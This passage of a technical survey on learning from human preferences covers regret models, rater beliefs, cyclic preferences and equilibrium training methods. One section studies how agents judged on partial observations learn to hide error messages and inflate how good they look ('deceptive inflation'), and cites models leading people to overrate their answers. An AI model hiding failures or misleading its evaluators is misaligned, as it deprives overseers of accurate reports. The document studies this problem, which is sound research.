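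Comparisons by regret can also show whether a risk is worth taking when error-free comparisons of returns cannot. Suppose a gamble loses 10 half the time and otherwise pays a prize, and the safe option pays 0. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. With either prize, people who compare returns without error rank winning first, the safe option second and losing last. People who compare regret rank both the winning and the losing clip above the safe one if the prize is 11, and below it if the prize is 9. Knox and colleagues prove that if people compare every pair of clips of a given length by regret, their choices always determine the set of optimal policies. These choices contain more information because the people making them have already worked out which action is best, which is a lot to ask of them when the task is difficult.

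### The delivery game

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a game with a known reward. Participants drove a van around a ten-by-ten grid. Each step took away 1 or 2 points depending on the road surface, a coin added 1, and a roadblock took away 1. Reaching the destination added 50 points, and hitting a sheep took away 50. Participants saw these rewards as sums of money. After playing, each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers excluded people who had misunderstood the task, which left 1,812 choices from 50 participants.

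They measured how well each model predicted choices it had not been fitted to. The average loss was 0.69 for random guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, which correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% for the observed choice. Regret was the better model, but neither predicted individual choices very well. A more direct test used pairs with the same difference in partial return. People still tended to choose the clip that improved the van's position more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* reports that a third model, based on the change in expected return over a clip, also fits human preferences better than partial return.

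The two models differed less in the policies they produced. With about 18 to 90 choices, the regret model produced a near-optimal policy more often than the partial-return model. With about 180 or more, both always produced one. But the researchers had collected some of the pairs to help the partial-return model, and without those pairs its policies did worse than moving at random.

The game was also small enough for the researchers to calculate the best possible return from every square. An algorithm that learns an unknown reward under the regret model needs these values for each reward it considers. Knox and colleagues approximated them from a set of policies prepared in advance. Doing the same for a language model would be much harder.

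### Treating an advantage as a reward

Most developers use the partial-return formula without checking what people were judging. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, work out what happens if people were in fact judging regret. Regret is also a sum over steps:

$$g_{\text{regret}}=\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t),\qquad A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$$

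The network therefore learns $A^*$, the optimal advantage function, which measures how much worse an action is than the best one available. In the corridor, the true reward is −1 for a step in either direction. A step towards the goal has an advantage of 0, while a step away has an advantage of −2 because the robot wastes that step and needs another to undo it.

If the network learns $A^*$ exactly, using it as a reward gives the same optimal policies as the true reward, whatever the discount factor. In every state, the best actions have an advantage of 0 and all others have a negative advantage, so a policy achieves the highest possible total, 0, only by always taking a best action.

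But, as with other step rewards, comparing clips of equal length doesn't determine the constant added to the reward for every step. The network may learn a reward of $c$ for steps towards the goal and $c-2$ for steps away. A step back and a step forward then give a total reward of $2c-2$. This is $-1$ when $c=0.5$, so the robot goes straight to the goal, but it is $1$ when $c=1.5$, so the robot can go back and forth forever and never arrive.

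Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds with simulated choices. They compared training with the learned advantage as the reward to taking the action with the highest learned advantage in each state. The results differed in 75 runs. In 73 of those, they could predict which method would do better from whether the most rewarding loop had a positive or negative total reward and whether the optimal policy ended the run.

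They partly fix this by including clips that continue after the run has ended, with zero reward for the extra steps. In the corridor, a clip that takes one step into the goal and then stays there has zero regret, as does a clip of two steps towards the goal. The clips' fitted scores are $c$ and $2c$, so equal preference requires $c=0$. On 30 grid worlds, including such clips moved the learned values in the right direction but did not fully correct them.

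An advantage function also works only in the environment where people made their comparisons. For the hospital robot, the advantages before the rewiring were 0 for button 1, −1 for button 2 and 0 for both deliveries. A robot trained on these numbers would make the same mistake after the rewiring as it did under reward Q.

Knox and colleagues use the same idea to reinterpret the training of chatbots such as ChatGPT. Training gives each reply a score and ignores the scores of later replies. Ignoring later scores is hard to justify if the scores are rewards, because a good reply can make the rest of the conversation better. If the scores are advantages, they already include that effect. But this interpretation requires raters to think ahead. Someone who judges only the text may mark down a clarifying question that would have led to a much better answer.

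### What people think the agent can do

The regret model assumes the agent will act optimally after the clip ends. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) replaces the optimal policy with $\pi_{\text{belief}}$, the policy the person expects the agent to follow, and scores a clip by $\sum_t\gamma^tA^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(s_t,a_t)$.

For example, suppose a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. Arriving safely by the cliff road is worth 1, crashing is worth −1, and taking the inland road is worth 0. If the car crashes on the cliff road with probability $q$, that road has an expected value of $1-2q$. A person who expects a 10% chance of a crash values the cliff road at 0.8 and prefers it. If the trained car actually crashes there 60% of the time, the cliff road's expected value is −0.2, and following the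 person's preference makes the car perform worse than if it took the inland road.

Dandekar and colleagues argue that people should judge as if the agent were perfect only if they provide unlimited comparisons without errors and the agent can carry out the optimal policy. Otherwise, the ideal belief about the agent is the one whose comparisons lead to the best policy that training can produce. They prove that if a person's value for one action in one state differs from the ideal by $\delta$, the trained policy loses at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ in expected return. With $\delta=0.2$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the loss is at most 2. The proof covers error-free comparisons of single steps and a policy that stores a separate action for each state.

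They also ran a simulation on a seven-by-seven grid with a goal worth 200 and two cliff squares worth −200. The agent moved at random some of the time, and a simulated person assumed either the correct share of random moves or a wrong one. The table shows the average return after training:

| Random moves the person assumed | Actual: 0% | Actual: 10% | Actual: 30% | Actual: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
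| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct assumption gave the best result in three of the four columns, though only narrowly in the 30% column. In the 10% column, assuming a perfect agent worked better. Assumptions closer to the truth did not always give better results. When the agent made no random moves, assuming 50% random moves worked better than assuming 30%.

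Participants in one study compared 15 pairs of videos of a simulated car. All the driving was legal, but one video in each pair showed faster driving that left less room for mistakes. Beforehand, one group saw the car drive well, another saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither. The researchers recruited 259 people and, after attention checks, analysed responses from 46 in each group. People who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen the good driving ($p=0.015$). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group.

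This is reasonable evidence that beliefs about an agent affect comparisons, but the crash video may also have made people more cautious about driving in general. GPT-4 rated participants' written comments as less favourable after the crash video, which suggests that the video did change their view of the car. The analysis also used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence, and the videos could have influenced which answers they were that confident about.

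Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters examples of the current policy's behaviour before they compare clips, and updating those examples as training continues. The examples have to be representative, since a developer could steer raters' choices by leaving out the failures. Raters would still have to guess how much the agent will improve, which depends partly on the comparisons they are about to make.

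### Judging from incomplete evidence

People also have to guess when they see only part of what happened. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study agents that observe everything while the person judging them does not. The person sees an observation $o$, such as a log file, and forms a belief $B(h\mid o)$ about which history $h$ produced it. They then compare behaviours by the average return they expect:

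$$G_{\text{obs}}(o)=\sum_h B(h\mid o)\,G(h)$$

If each history always produces the same observation, standard RLHF learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ in place of the true return $G$.

In one of their examples, an agent installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 6, a failure with a visible error −3, a hidden failure −4, and skipping the installation 0. Hidden failures and skipped installations both leave an empty log. A person who sees an empty log thinks there is a 25% chance of a hidden failure, so they value the empty log at −1.

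| Policy | True average | Average as judged from the log |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Skip | 0 | −1.0 |

Training on this person's comparisons favours hiding errors. It would stop favouring this only if the person believed that more than 75% of empty logs hide a failure.

Distrust can cause a different problem. Suppose another installation always succeeds, and is worth 6 with a short log that doesn't mention successes or 5 with a long, tedious log that does. If the person sees only a 50% chance that the agent installed anything, they value the short log at 3, and the agent learns to produce the long one. Lang and colleagues call this "overjustification", and use "deceptive inflation" for hiding errors.

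When judging by appearances leads to the wrong policy, the person must overrate that policy's runs more than the truly best policy's, underrate them less, or both. Let $E^+$ be the average amount by which the person overrates a policy's runs and $E^-$ the average amount by which they underrate them. The policy's apparent value minus its true value is then $E^+-E^-$. The policy that looks best has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the truly best policy, so its $E^+-E^-$ must be larger. This requires a higher $E^+$ or a lower $E^-$, but it doesn't require the agent to intend to deceive anyone.

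*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites two cases in which people misjudged the behaviour they were evaluating. In a 2017 simulation, people watching a video sometimes thought a robot hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball, and so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. In a 2024 experiment, language models led people with limited time or expertise to overrate the models' answers and programs.

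### When the true return is recoverable

A natural reply is that the developer should model the person's beliefs. If a person approves of the robot hand because they think it has grasped the ball, the developer can give the credit to grasping. Lang and colleagues work out when this is enough, assuming that the developer knows $B$ exactly. Comparisons cannot distinguish between two returns if, apart from a constant, they differ by a function $D$ for which

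$$\sum_h B(h\mid o)\,D(h)=0\quad\text{for every observation } o$$

The true return is therefore recoverable, up to a constant, exactly when the only such $D$ that a step reward could produce is zero everywhere.

In the example with hidden errors, comparisons show that an empty log is worth −1, but they don't determine the values of the two outcomes behind it. A hidden failure could be worth −4 and a skipped installation 0, or they could be worth 5 and −3. With a 25% chance of a hidden failure, both pairs average −1. Hiding errors is a bad policy under the first pair and the best policy under the second. Even a perfect model of the person's beliefs wouldn't determine which pair is correct. Unlike the ambiguity from potential shaping, this one affects what the agent should do.

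More varied evidence can resolve it. Suppose the log sometimes states that the agent skipped the installation. Comparisons with those logs show that skipping is worth 0, so a hidden failure must be worth −4. But the answer now depends on the probability that the developer thinks the person assigns to a hidden failure:

| Probability the developer assumes | Inferred value of a hidden failure | Optimal policy |
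|---|---|---|
| 20% | −5 | show errors |
| 25% (correct) | −4 | show errors |
| 33.3% | −3 | either |
| 50% | −2 | hide errors |

Lang and colleagues prove that when the comparisons determine the return, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. In the table, the developer can be wrong by about 8 percentage points before the policy changes, but this margin will differ from task to task.

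They tested the approach on two software examples with a simulated person whose beliefs they knew. Standard RLHF found the best policy in none of four settings, while the version that accounted for the person's beliefs found it in three. In one of those three, the comparisons did not determine the return, and they attributed the success to luck.

Because people do not assign probabilities to every possible history of a computer, Lang and Forré assume that they judge a few features, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it is well explained, and add up the values of the features they think are present. The developer can infer these values if people's beliefs about which features are present vary enough between answers. If people always think an answer is correct to the same degree that it is well explained, the developer can infer only the combined value of the two features. Comparisons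 that include an answer they recognise as correct but badly explained would let the developer infer each value separately.

Lang and Forré also show that the developer's model does not need to use the same features as the person. The model is sufficient if it can represent every return and every pattern of feedback compatible with the person's true beliefs, and if its own beliefs vary enough to determine the return. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but have not tested this.

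### Evidence for choosing between the models

We cannot tell from comparisons in a single environment whether people judge partial return or regret, because a person who judges regret under the true reward makes the same choices as one who judges partial return with $A^*$ as the reward. Knox and colleagues could compare the two models only because they had taught participants the reward. Lang and colleagues cite a more general result from 2018, that we cannot infer both what people want and how they choose from their choices without further assumptions.

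Researchers can learn more by changing something outside the clip. In the corridor, they could move the goal to the other end and show the same clips again. People who value steps in one direction for their own sake would make the same choices, while people who judge regret would reverse them. To test whether beliefs about the agent affect choices, researchers can keep the task the same and change what people know about the agent's abilities, as Dandekar and colleagues did with their videos. Neither the partial-return model nor the regret model predicts that this would change people's choices.

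These tests could show that a better model of the person is worth using, but someone has to see more of what happened to supply information that people never had. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many quick judgements based on partial evidence with a smaller number based on full inspection, or letting people question the agent about what they cannot see. Questioning helps only if the answers are reliable. In the installation example, a developer could take a random sample of runs with empty logs, ask the person what they expect to find on the computer, and then inspect it. This would measure the person's beliefs and let them compare hidden failures directly with skipped installations.

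## Cyclic and incomparable preferences

A reward model has to score every answer on a single scale. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can match all three preferences. People may also find two answers good in such different ways that neither is better, without thinking them equal, and a single scale can't represent that either.

### When choices fit a single scale

Let $\ell_{ij}$ be the log-odds of people choosing answer $i$ over answer $j$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, $\ell_{ij}=r_i-r_j$, so the log-odds around any loop cancel:

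$$\ell_{AB}+\ell_{BC}+\ell_{CA}=(r_A-r_B)+(r_B-r_C)+(r_C-r_A)=0$$

The converse also holds. As *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) sets out, if the sum is zero for every three answers, some set of rewards reproduces all the log-odds exactly. We can find it by giving one answer a reward of 0 and every other answer its log-odds against that one. (If people have compared only some of the pairs, longer loops matter too. Comparisons of A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A contain no loop of three, but the sum around all four must still be zero.)

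Suppose people choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time. The log-odds around this cycle sum to 3 ln 2, or about 2.08, but any set of rewards would make them sum to zero, so no rewards fit all three rates. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, every answer wins half of its comparisons, and the best fit gives all three the same reward. If nobody compares A with C, rewards can fit the other two rates perfectly and A gets the highest reward, but those rewards imply that 80% of people would choose A over C, when only a third would. Leaving out the comparisons between A and B instead gives B the highest reward, and leaving out those between B and C gives it to C. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) uses a similar example to show that the answer RLHF favours can depend on which pairs people compared.

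The sum can be nonzero even when there is no cycle. In the earlier example, people chose B over A and C over B two thirds of the time, and C over A 60% of the time. The sum is 0.98, but the preferences are transitive, and the best-fitting rewards put A, B and C in the right order while getting the percentages wrong.

We can split any set of log-odds into a part that comes from rewards and a cyclic part. For three answers, the cyclic part of each log-odds is a third of the sum of the log-odds around the loop. In the transitive example it is 0.33, which leaves reward gaps of 0.37 between neighbouring answers. In the example with the cycle it is ln 2, which leaves reward gaps of zero.

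### How often preferences form cycles

People who make random errors sometimes produce cycles even if their preferences fit a single scale. With rewards of 0, ln 2 and ln 4 and one verdict per pair, the three verdicts form a cycle 18% of the time, and the two possible directions are equally likely, at 8.9% each. Someone who chose at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time. When people choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time, one direction occurs 29.6% of the time and the other 3.7%. In general, the ratio of the two chances is $e^{S}$, where $S$ is the sum of the log-odds around the loop. Repeated verdicts on the same three answers can therefore separate cyclic preferences from errors if cycles in each direction are counted separately.

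*How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025) studied individual people's choices between ways of dividing a budget into three parts. Of 76 participants, 69 made no cyclic choices. One of the other seven chose 25/50/25 over 42/32/26, 42/32/26 over 25/32/43, and 25/32/43 over 25/50/25. Careless errors could explain cycles in so few people. But only 26 participants kept the same order of preference when the researchers transformed the options to three different degrees. The study is only indirect evidence about the people who compare answers for RLHF, because budgets are very different from answers to prompts.

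There is more evidence on language models that act as judges, which matters because developers also train on their verdicts. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, took answers from three models to each instruction in AlpacaEval, a standard benchmark, and asked a judge to compare every pair. They showed each pair in both orders, twice per order, and averaged the results. They repeated this for four sets of three models. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports rates for long answers to questions:

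| Judge | Answers compared | Share of cycles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | AlpacaEval | 4.0% to 8.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | AlpacaEval | 20.9% to 22.9% |
| GPT-4o | long answers | 4.7% |
| Llama-4 | long answers | 12.2% |
| Gemini-2.5 | long answers | 15.3% |

The two sets of rates are not directly comparable, because *LFQA-HP-1M* leaves out some triples that could not form a cycle. GPT-3.5-Turbo did only slightly better than random choice. Xu and colleagues suggest that it could not distinguish the answers by quality and so relied on biases, such as favouring an answer for its position in the prompt.

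Researchers disagree about whether better judges produce fewer cycles. The literature review in *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) concludes that weaker judges produce more cycles. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites other work from the same year that found no steady improvement with capability, and the high rate for Gemini-2.5 fits that finding better. The cited work also attributed 85% to 90% of violations to ties. GPT-4-Turbo produced the most cycles when all three models were similar in quality. Most recorded cycles therefore seem to involve answers of nearly equal quality, where choosing the wrong one does little harm.

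Averaging also tends to remove cycles. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all instructions, they found no cycles among 20 models. The win rates still deviated from the Bradley-Terry formula, and rankings based on comparisons with a single baseline model changed with the choice of baseline. Comparing every pair of models and fitting Bradley-Terry scores raised the rank correlation with a ranking based on human votes from 95.0% to 96.4%.

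### Models that compare two answers at once

A preference model can take a prompt and two answers as input and return the probability that people prefer the first, rather than scoring each answer separately. This allows it to represent any pattern of choices between pairs, including cycles, but it requires more evaluations. Comparing every pair among 100 candidate answers takes 4,950 evaluations, while scoring them with a reward model takes 100.

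The General Preference Model avoids most of this cost by turning each answer into a vector. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, describe its formula for the log-odds of choosing $y_i$ over $y_j$:

$$s(y_i,y_j)=v_i^{\top}W\,v_j,\qquad W^{\top}=-W$$

The condition on the matrix $W$ ensures that swapping the answers reverses the sign of the score. For vectors of length 1 in two dimensions, the score is a constant times the sine of the angle from $v_i$ to $v_j$. If we place A, B and C at 0°, 120° and 240° on a circle, the angle from each answer to the next has a sine of 0.87. A constant of 0.80 then gives log-odds of ln 2 for A over B, B over C and C over A, as required.

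A fourth answer, D, that beats all three cannot be placed on the circle, because an answer beats only those less than half a turn ahead of it, and A, B and C are too spread out to fit into half a circle. Huang and colleagues prove that higher dimensions allow such an answer for some cycles, but that any fixed number of dimensions rules it out for some other cycle. This is a serious flaw, since a preference model should at least be able to represent one answer as better than all the others.

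They propose adding an ordinary reward:

$$s(y_i,y_j)=r(y_i)-r(y_j)+v_i^{\top}W\,v_j$$

If D has a reward of 2 and the other three answers have 0, D beats them all wherever its vector lies, because the cyclic term never exceeds 0.80 in this example. The number of evaluations still grows only in proportion to the number of answers.

### The von Neumann winner

Representing a cycle does not tell us which policy to train. Without a penalty, a policy that always gives A loses to one that always gives C, which loses to one that always gives B, which loses to the first. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, use a definition of the best policy from game theory and voting theory. A von Neumann winner is a policy $\pi^*$ that wins at least half of its comparisons against every other policy, on average:

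$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*,\;y'\sim\pi'}\big[P(y\succ y')\big]\ge\tfrac12\quad\text{for every policy }\pi'$$

Such a policy always exists. It is also an equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a policy and the player whose answer people prefer wins. In the example, the uniform mixture of A, B and C is the von Neumann winner. Against A, it draws A a third of the time and ties, draws B a third of the time and wins a third of those comparisons, and draws C a third of the time and wins two thirds of those:

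$$\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac13+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac23=\tfrac12$$

By symmetry it also wins half the time against B and against C, and therefore against any mixture of the three.

The result is less intuitive when the cycle is uneven. If people choose A over B 60% of the time, B over C 70% and C over A 80%, the von Neumann winner gives A 33% of the time, B 50% and C 17%. C gets the smallest share even though it wins by the largest margin. If people chose C over A 90% of the time, C's share would fall to 14%. A would be a weaker rival, which would help B because B loses only to A. C's share would fall because B beats C.

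Probably no one who supplied these choices wanted this mixture. A designer with a target policy in mind can usually name it, but cyclic choices do not contain that information. The von Neumann winner is a reasonable rule when people have not settled on a best answer, but it guarantees only that no other policy would beat it more than half the time. A user who asks for medical advice twice and gets different answers may care more about consistency than about this guarantee. If the cycle comes from errors in comparing three nearly equal answers, mixing them and picking one are both harmless.

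A cycle can also arise when one person applies several criteria. Suppose three answers rank A > B > C on accuracy, B > C > A on clarity, and C > A > B on brevity. Someone who chooses the answer that wins on two of the three criteria will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Pooling the choices of three groups of people with these rankings has the same effect. A designer would probably do better to ask which criterion matters most for the task than to train a policy that mixes the three answers.

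The von Neumann winner does not protect minority preferences, because it always gives the answer that beats each of the others, even if that answer gets only 51% of the choices. It also depends on how often a policy wins, not by how much. Suppose a cautious policy always gets a reward of 0, while a reckless one gets 1 in 90% of runs and −100 in the rest. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people prefer the reckless run to the cautious one 73% of the time when it goes well and almost never when it goes badly. The reckless policy therefore wins about 66% of comparisons overall, although its expected reward is −9.1. Wang and colleagues accordingly say that the von Neumann winner is the reward-maximising policy if an underlying reward exists and actions have predictable effects.

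### Training towards an equilibrium

Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback in 2024. It trains a policy to win against the best possible rival, with a KL penalty on both:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\,y'\sim\pi'}\big[P(y\succ y')\big]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi'\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Nash learning resembles the IPO method of Azar and colleagues, which also rewards win rates but measures them against a fixed distribution of rival responses. In the even cycle, suppose the reference model gives A 80% of the time and also supplies the rivals. C then has the highest win rate, and at $\beta=0.01$ IPO would almost always give C. If the developer repeated the training, each time using the new policy as both the reference and the source of rivals, the policy would move to B and then back to A. Nash learning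 instead looks for a policy that remains optimal when its own responses are the rivals. With a positive penalty, exactly one such policy exists, and in this example it approaches the uniform mixture as the penalty weakens.

Pásztor and colleagues object that such a policy has to be random whenever no answer beats all the others, and that training can be slow to converge because both sides keep changing. Their alternative has the two players move in turn. A Leader gives an answer, and a Follower sees it and tries to give a better one. Without a penalty, the Leader gains nothing by choosing at random, so it picks the answer whose worst defeat is mildest:

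$$\max_{y}\min_{y'}P(y\succ y')$$

In the uneven cycle this is B, which wins 40% of its comparisons with A, its strongest rival. The Follower responds to B with A, to A with C, and to C with B.

This is meant to help an individual user who asks for another answer. In the even cycle, someone who likes A best has a 56% chance of seeing it within two independent draws from the uniform mixture and a 70% chance within three. With the Leader and Follower, the chances are 67% and 100%. But drawing answers at random without repeats would do equally well here, so the example mainly shows the value of avoiding repeats.

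Pásztor and colleagues tested the method by training a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on preferences from a dataset of 11,826 human-annotated dialogues. They compared answers using a preference model fitted to the same dataset. The Leader's answers beat the original model's 73% of the time, compared with 72% for Nash learning and 59% for a standard RLHF method. The Leader and Nash learning were practically tied against each other. The Follower's answers beat the original model's 80% of the time and the Leader's 60.5% of the time, but this required generating a second answer.

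In a larger test with an 8-billion-parameter model, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 8.8% to 35.0% for the Leader and 44.6% for the Follower. DPO with the same starting model and prompts reached 33.4%. However, the Follower's accuracy on instructions that a program could check fell from 67.5% to 61.9%, while DPO raised it to 75.2%. Language models judged the preferences in both tests. The results do not separate prompts with cyclic preferences from those without, so they are evidence that the training method works well, but not that it does so because of how it handles cycles.

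Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, think the worst-case rival makes Nash learning too pessimistic. They start with an answer $x$ from the reference model and repeatedly replace it with a new answer $y$, chosen with probability

$$P(x\to y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{U(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

where $U(x,y)$ measures how strongly people prefer $y$ to $x$, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. We can use the log-odds for $U$. In the even cycle with a uniform reference model, an answer of A then stays A with probability 2/7, becomes B with probability 1/7 and becomes C with probability 4/7. After many steps the probability of each answer settles down, and these long-run probabilities are the trained policy.

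The two researchers prove that the chain settles faster when the preferences are closer to a single scale. With preferences that fit the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, it reaches the RLHF solution in one step. In the even cycle, each step cuts the remaining distance by at least 31%. They also prove that when the cyclic part is small, the chain and Nash learning differ from RLHF in nearly the same way, and that two steps of the chain capture most of this difference.

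For the uneven cycle, with a uniform reference model and equal numbers of comparisons, the methods have these solutions:

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, extremely weak penalty | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Nash learning, no penalty | 33% | 50% | 17% |
| Stackelberg Leader, no penalty | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| RLHF, $\beta=1$ | 25% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Nash learning with log-odds, $\beta=1$ | 25% | 41% | 34% |
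| Markov chain with log-odds | 27% | 39% | 34% |

The last three rows are very similar even though the log-odds around this loop add up to 2.6. The choice of method makes a large difference only when the penalty is weak, and in that case the preferences do not determine which solution is right.

Huang and colleagues also aim for a Nash equilibrium. Because their preference model has separate terms for rewards and cycles, training can start with the rewards and add the cyclic part gradually. On RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, adding the cyclic part to a model based on Gemma-2B-it improved accuracy by 1.23%. A language model trained with this preference model had a length-adjusted win rate of 44.75% on AlpacaEval. The preference model did particularly well on RewardBench 2's ties section. But answers that all tie have log-odds of zero and fit a single scale, so doing well on that section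 is not evidence of cycles in people's preferences.

### Learning with and without an underlying reward

Wang and colleagues ask whether learning from comparisons is harder than learning from rewards. If people's choices come from an underlying reward, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can be used almost unchanged. A procedure between the algorithm and the people supplies the rewards:

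1. It keeps a set of reward functions that fit the comparisons so far.
2. When the algorithm needs the reward for a trajectory, the procedure checks whether the functions in the set roughly agree on it. If they do, it returns that number without asking anyone.
3. Otherwise, people compare the trajectory with one fixed trajectory several times. If they prefer it 80% of the time, for example, its reward is ln 4 higher. The procedure returns this number and removes the functions that no longer fit.

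The algorithm needs no more runs in the environment than it would with true rewards. The number of questions depends on how complicated the reward might be, not on how long training lasts.

The method only works if the formula that links rewards to choices is known. Wang and colleagues show that even with only two candidate formulas, it can be impossible to tell which policy is optimal. The formula must also be steep enough that a change in reward noticeably changes people's choices. Their upper bound on the number of questions grows with $1/\alpha^2$, where $\alpha$ is the smallest slope over the range of possible reward differences. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, $1/\alpha^2$ is about 26 if rewards differ by at most 1, but about 485 million if they can differ by 10. Wang and colleagues say that learning from preferences takes few or no extra resources, which is true of runs in the environment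 but not necessarily of people's time.

If there is no underlying reward, the learning problem becomes a game between two players, each acting in its own copy of the environment. People compare the two trajectories, and the player whose trajectory they prefer wins. Any equilibrium policy of this game is a von Neumann winner. When preferences depend only on how the trajectories end, each player can use an existing algorithm designed for rewards that change unpredictably. A single answer from a language model meets this condition because its trajectory ends with the complete text. If an algorithm's total shortfall grows with the square root of the number of trajectories, halving the error takes four times as many trajectories.

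An algorithm can in principle learn from cyclic preferences, with guarantees similar to those for learning from rewards. But these guarantees concern the von Neumann winner, so they are useful only to a designer who would accept it as the target policy.

### Optimal policies that no reward expresses

Preferences without cycles can fail to fit any reward but still have a best policy. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, study preferences between lotteries over trajectories of limited length. They call a policy optimal if no other policy leads to a better lottery from any history that can occur. They prove that a deterministic optimal policy exists if the preferences are complete, transitive and consistent.

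Consistency is a weaker form of the independence axiom. It requires that a person who likes $B$ at least as much as $A$ still does after each is mixed with the same third lottery. A strict preference can become a tie, which full independence forbids, but it cannot reverse.

One of their examples treats any chance of a disaster as unacceptable. Lotteries with no chance of disaster rank above all others and are ordered by average utility. The others are ordered only by their chance of disaster. A safe trip that delivers ten parcels is better than a safe trip that delivers six, but mixing each with a 1% chance of disaster makes them equal. These preferences are therefore consistent but not independent. Their other example uses a second objective to break ties in the first. These preferences satisfy independence but not continuity. No expected reward can represent either set of preferences, yet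 both always have an optimal policy.

The delivery robot's 5% accident cap violates consistency because the owner's preference between hurrying and going slowly reversed when the robot might stay in its dock. This is why the robot's best policy could be a random mixture. Without consistency, there may be no optimal policy in this sense, because the best plan at the start can require an action that is no longer best when the time comes to take it.

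An agent with limited memory can act optimally only if a further condition holds. Whenever it cannot distinguish certain histories of the same length, a single action must be optimal after all of them. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that this condition is also sufficient if it holds for every such group of histories.

The theorem assumes transitivity, so it does not cover cycles. When people choose A over B, B over C and C over A, no deterministic policy can be optimal, because people prefer another option to whichever one it picks.

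### When neither option is better

Preferences can also be incomplete. For example, a driver may be unable to rank a fast, risky route against a slow, safe one. Drago and colleagues add "incomparable" to the possible answers "better", "worse" and "equal". They consider only incomparability caused by conflicting objectives, not by a lack of information or an unclear question.

A small improvement to one option can show whether two options are equal or incomparable. Suppose a driver cannot choose between a fast route and a slower one. If the routes are equal, making the fast one a minute shorter would make it better than the other. If they are incomparable, the driver may still be unable to choose.

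Forcing a choice hides this difference. Suppose people who cannot decide choose at random, so they pick the slow route half the time against both the original fast route and the improved one. If they choose the improved fast route over the original 90% of the time, the log-odds around the loop add up to ln 9 instead of zero, so no rewards fit exactly, even though nobody has cyclic preferences. With equal numbers of comparisons, the best fit predicts that 64% of people would choose the improved fast route over the slow one. A policy trained on these rewards would favour the improved fast route, although people had no such preference.

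Drago and colleagues extend the Bradley-Terry model to $d$ objectives. Let $\delta_k$ be the difference between the two options on objective $k$. Each of the four answers has a score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| first is better | $\tfrac12\sum_k\delta_k$ |
| second is better | $-\tfrac12\sum_k\delta_k$ |
| equal | $\alpha$ |
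| incomparable | $\gamma\sqrt{d}\,\mathrm{std}(\delta)+\beta$ |

The standard deviation is large when one option is much better on some objectives and much worse on others. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how readily people call options equal or incomparable, and $\gamma$ sets how sensitive they are to conflict between objectives. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty.) With one objective and only the first two answers allowed, the formula is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

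With speed and safety as the objectives, and $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$ and $\gamma=1/\sqrt2$, the model makes these predictions:

| Advantage of the first option (speed, safety) | First better | Second better | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | 94% | 0% | 5% | 2% |
| 0, 0 | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| 4, −4 | 2% | 2% | 5% | 92% |
| 4, 0 | 42% | 1% | 15% | 42% |

The first three rows are sensible. In the last row, the first option is much faster and just as safe, so it is hard to see why people would often call the two incomparable. A higher $\gamma$ would make that answer even more likely. Drago and colleagues' conditions for a good model allow this because they cover only options that are equal or that differ greatly on every objective.

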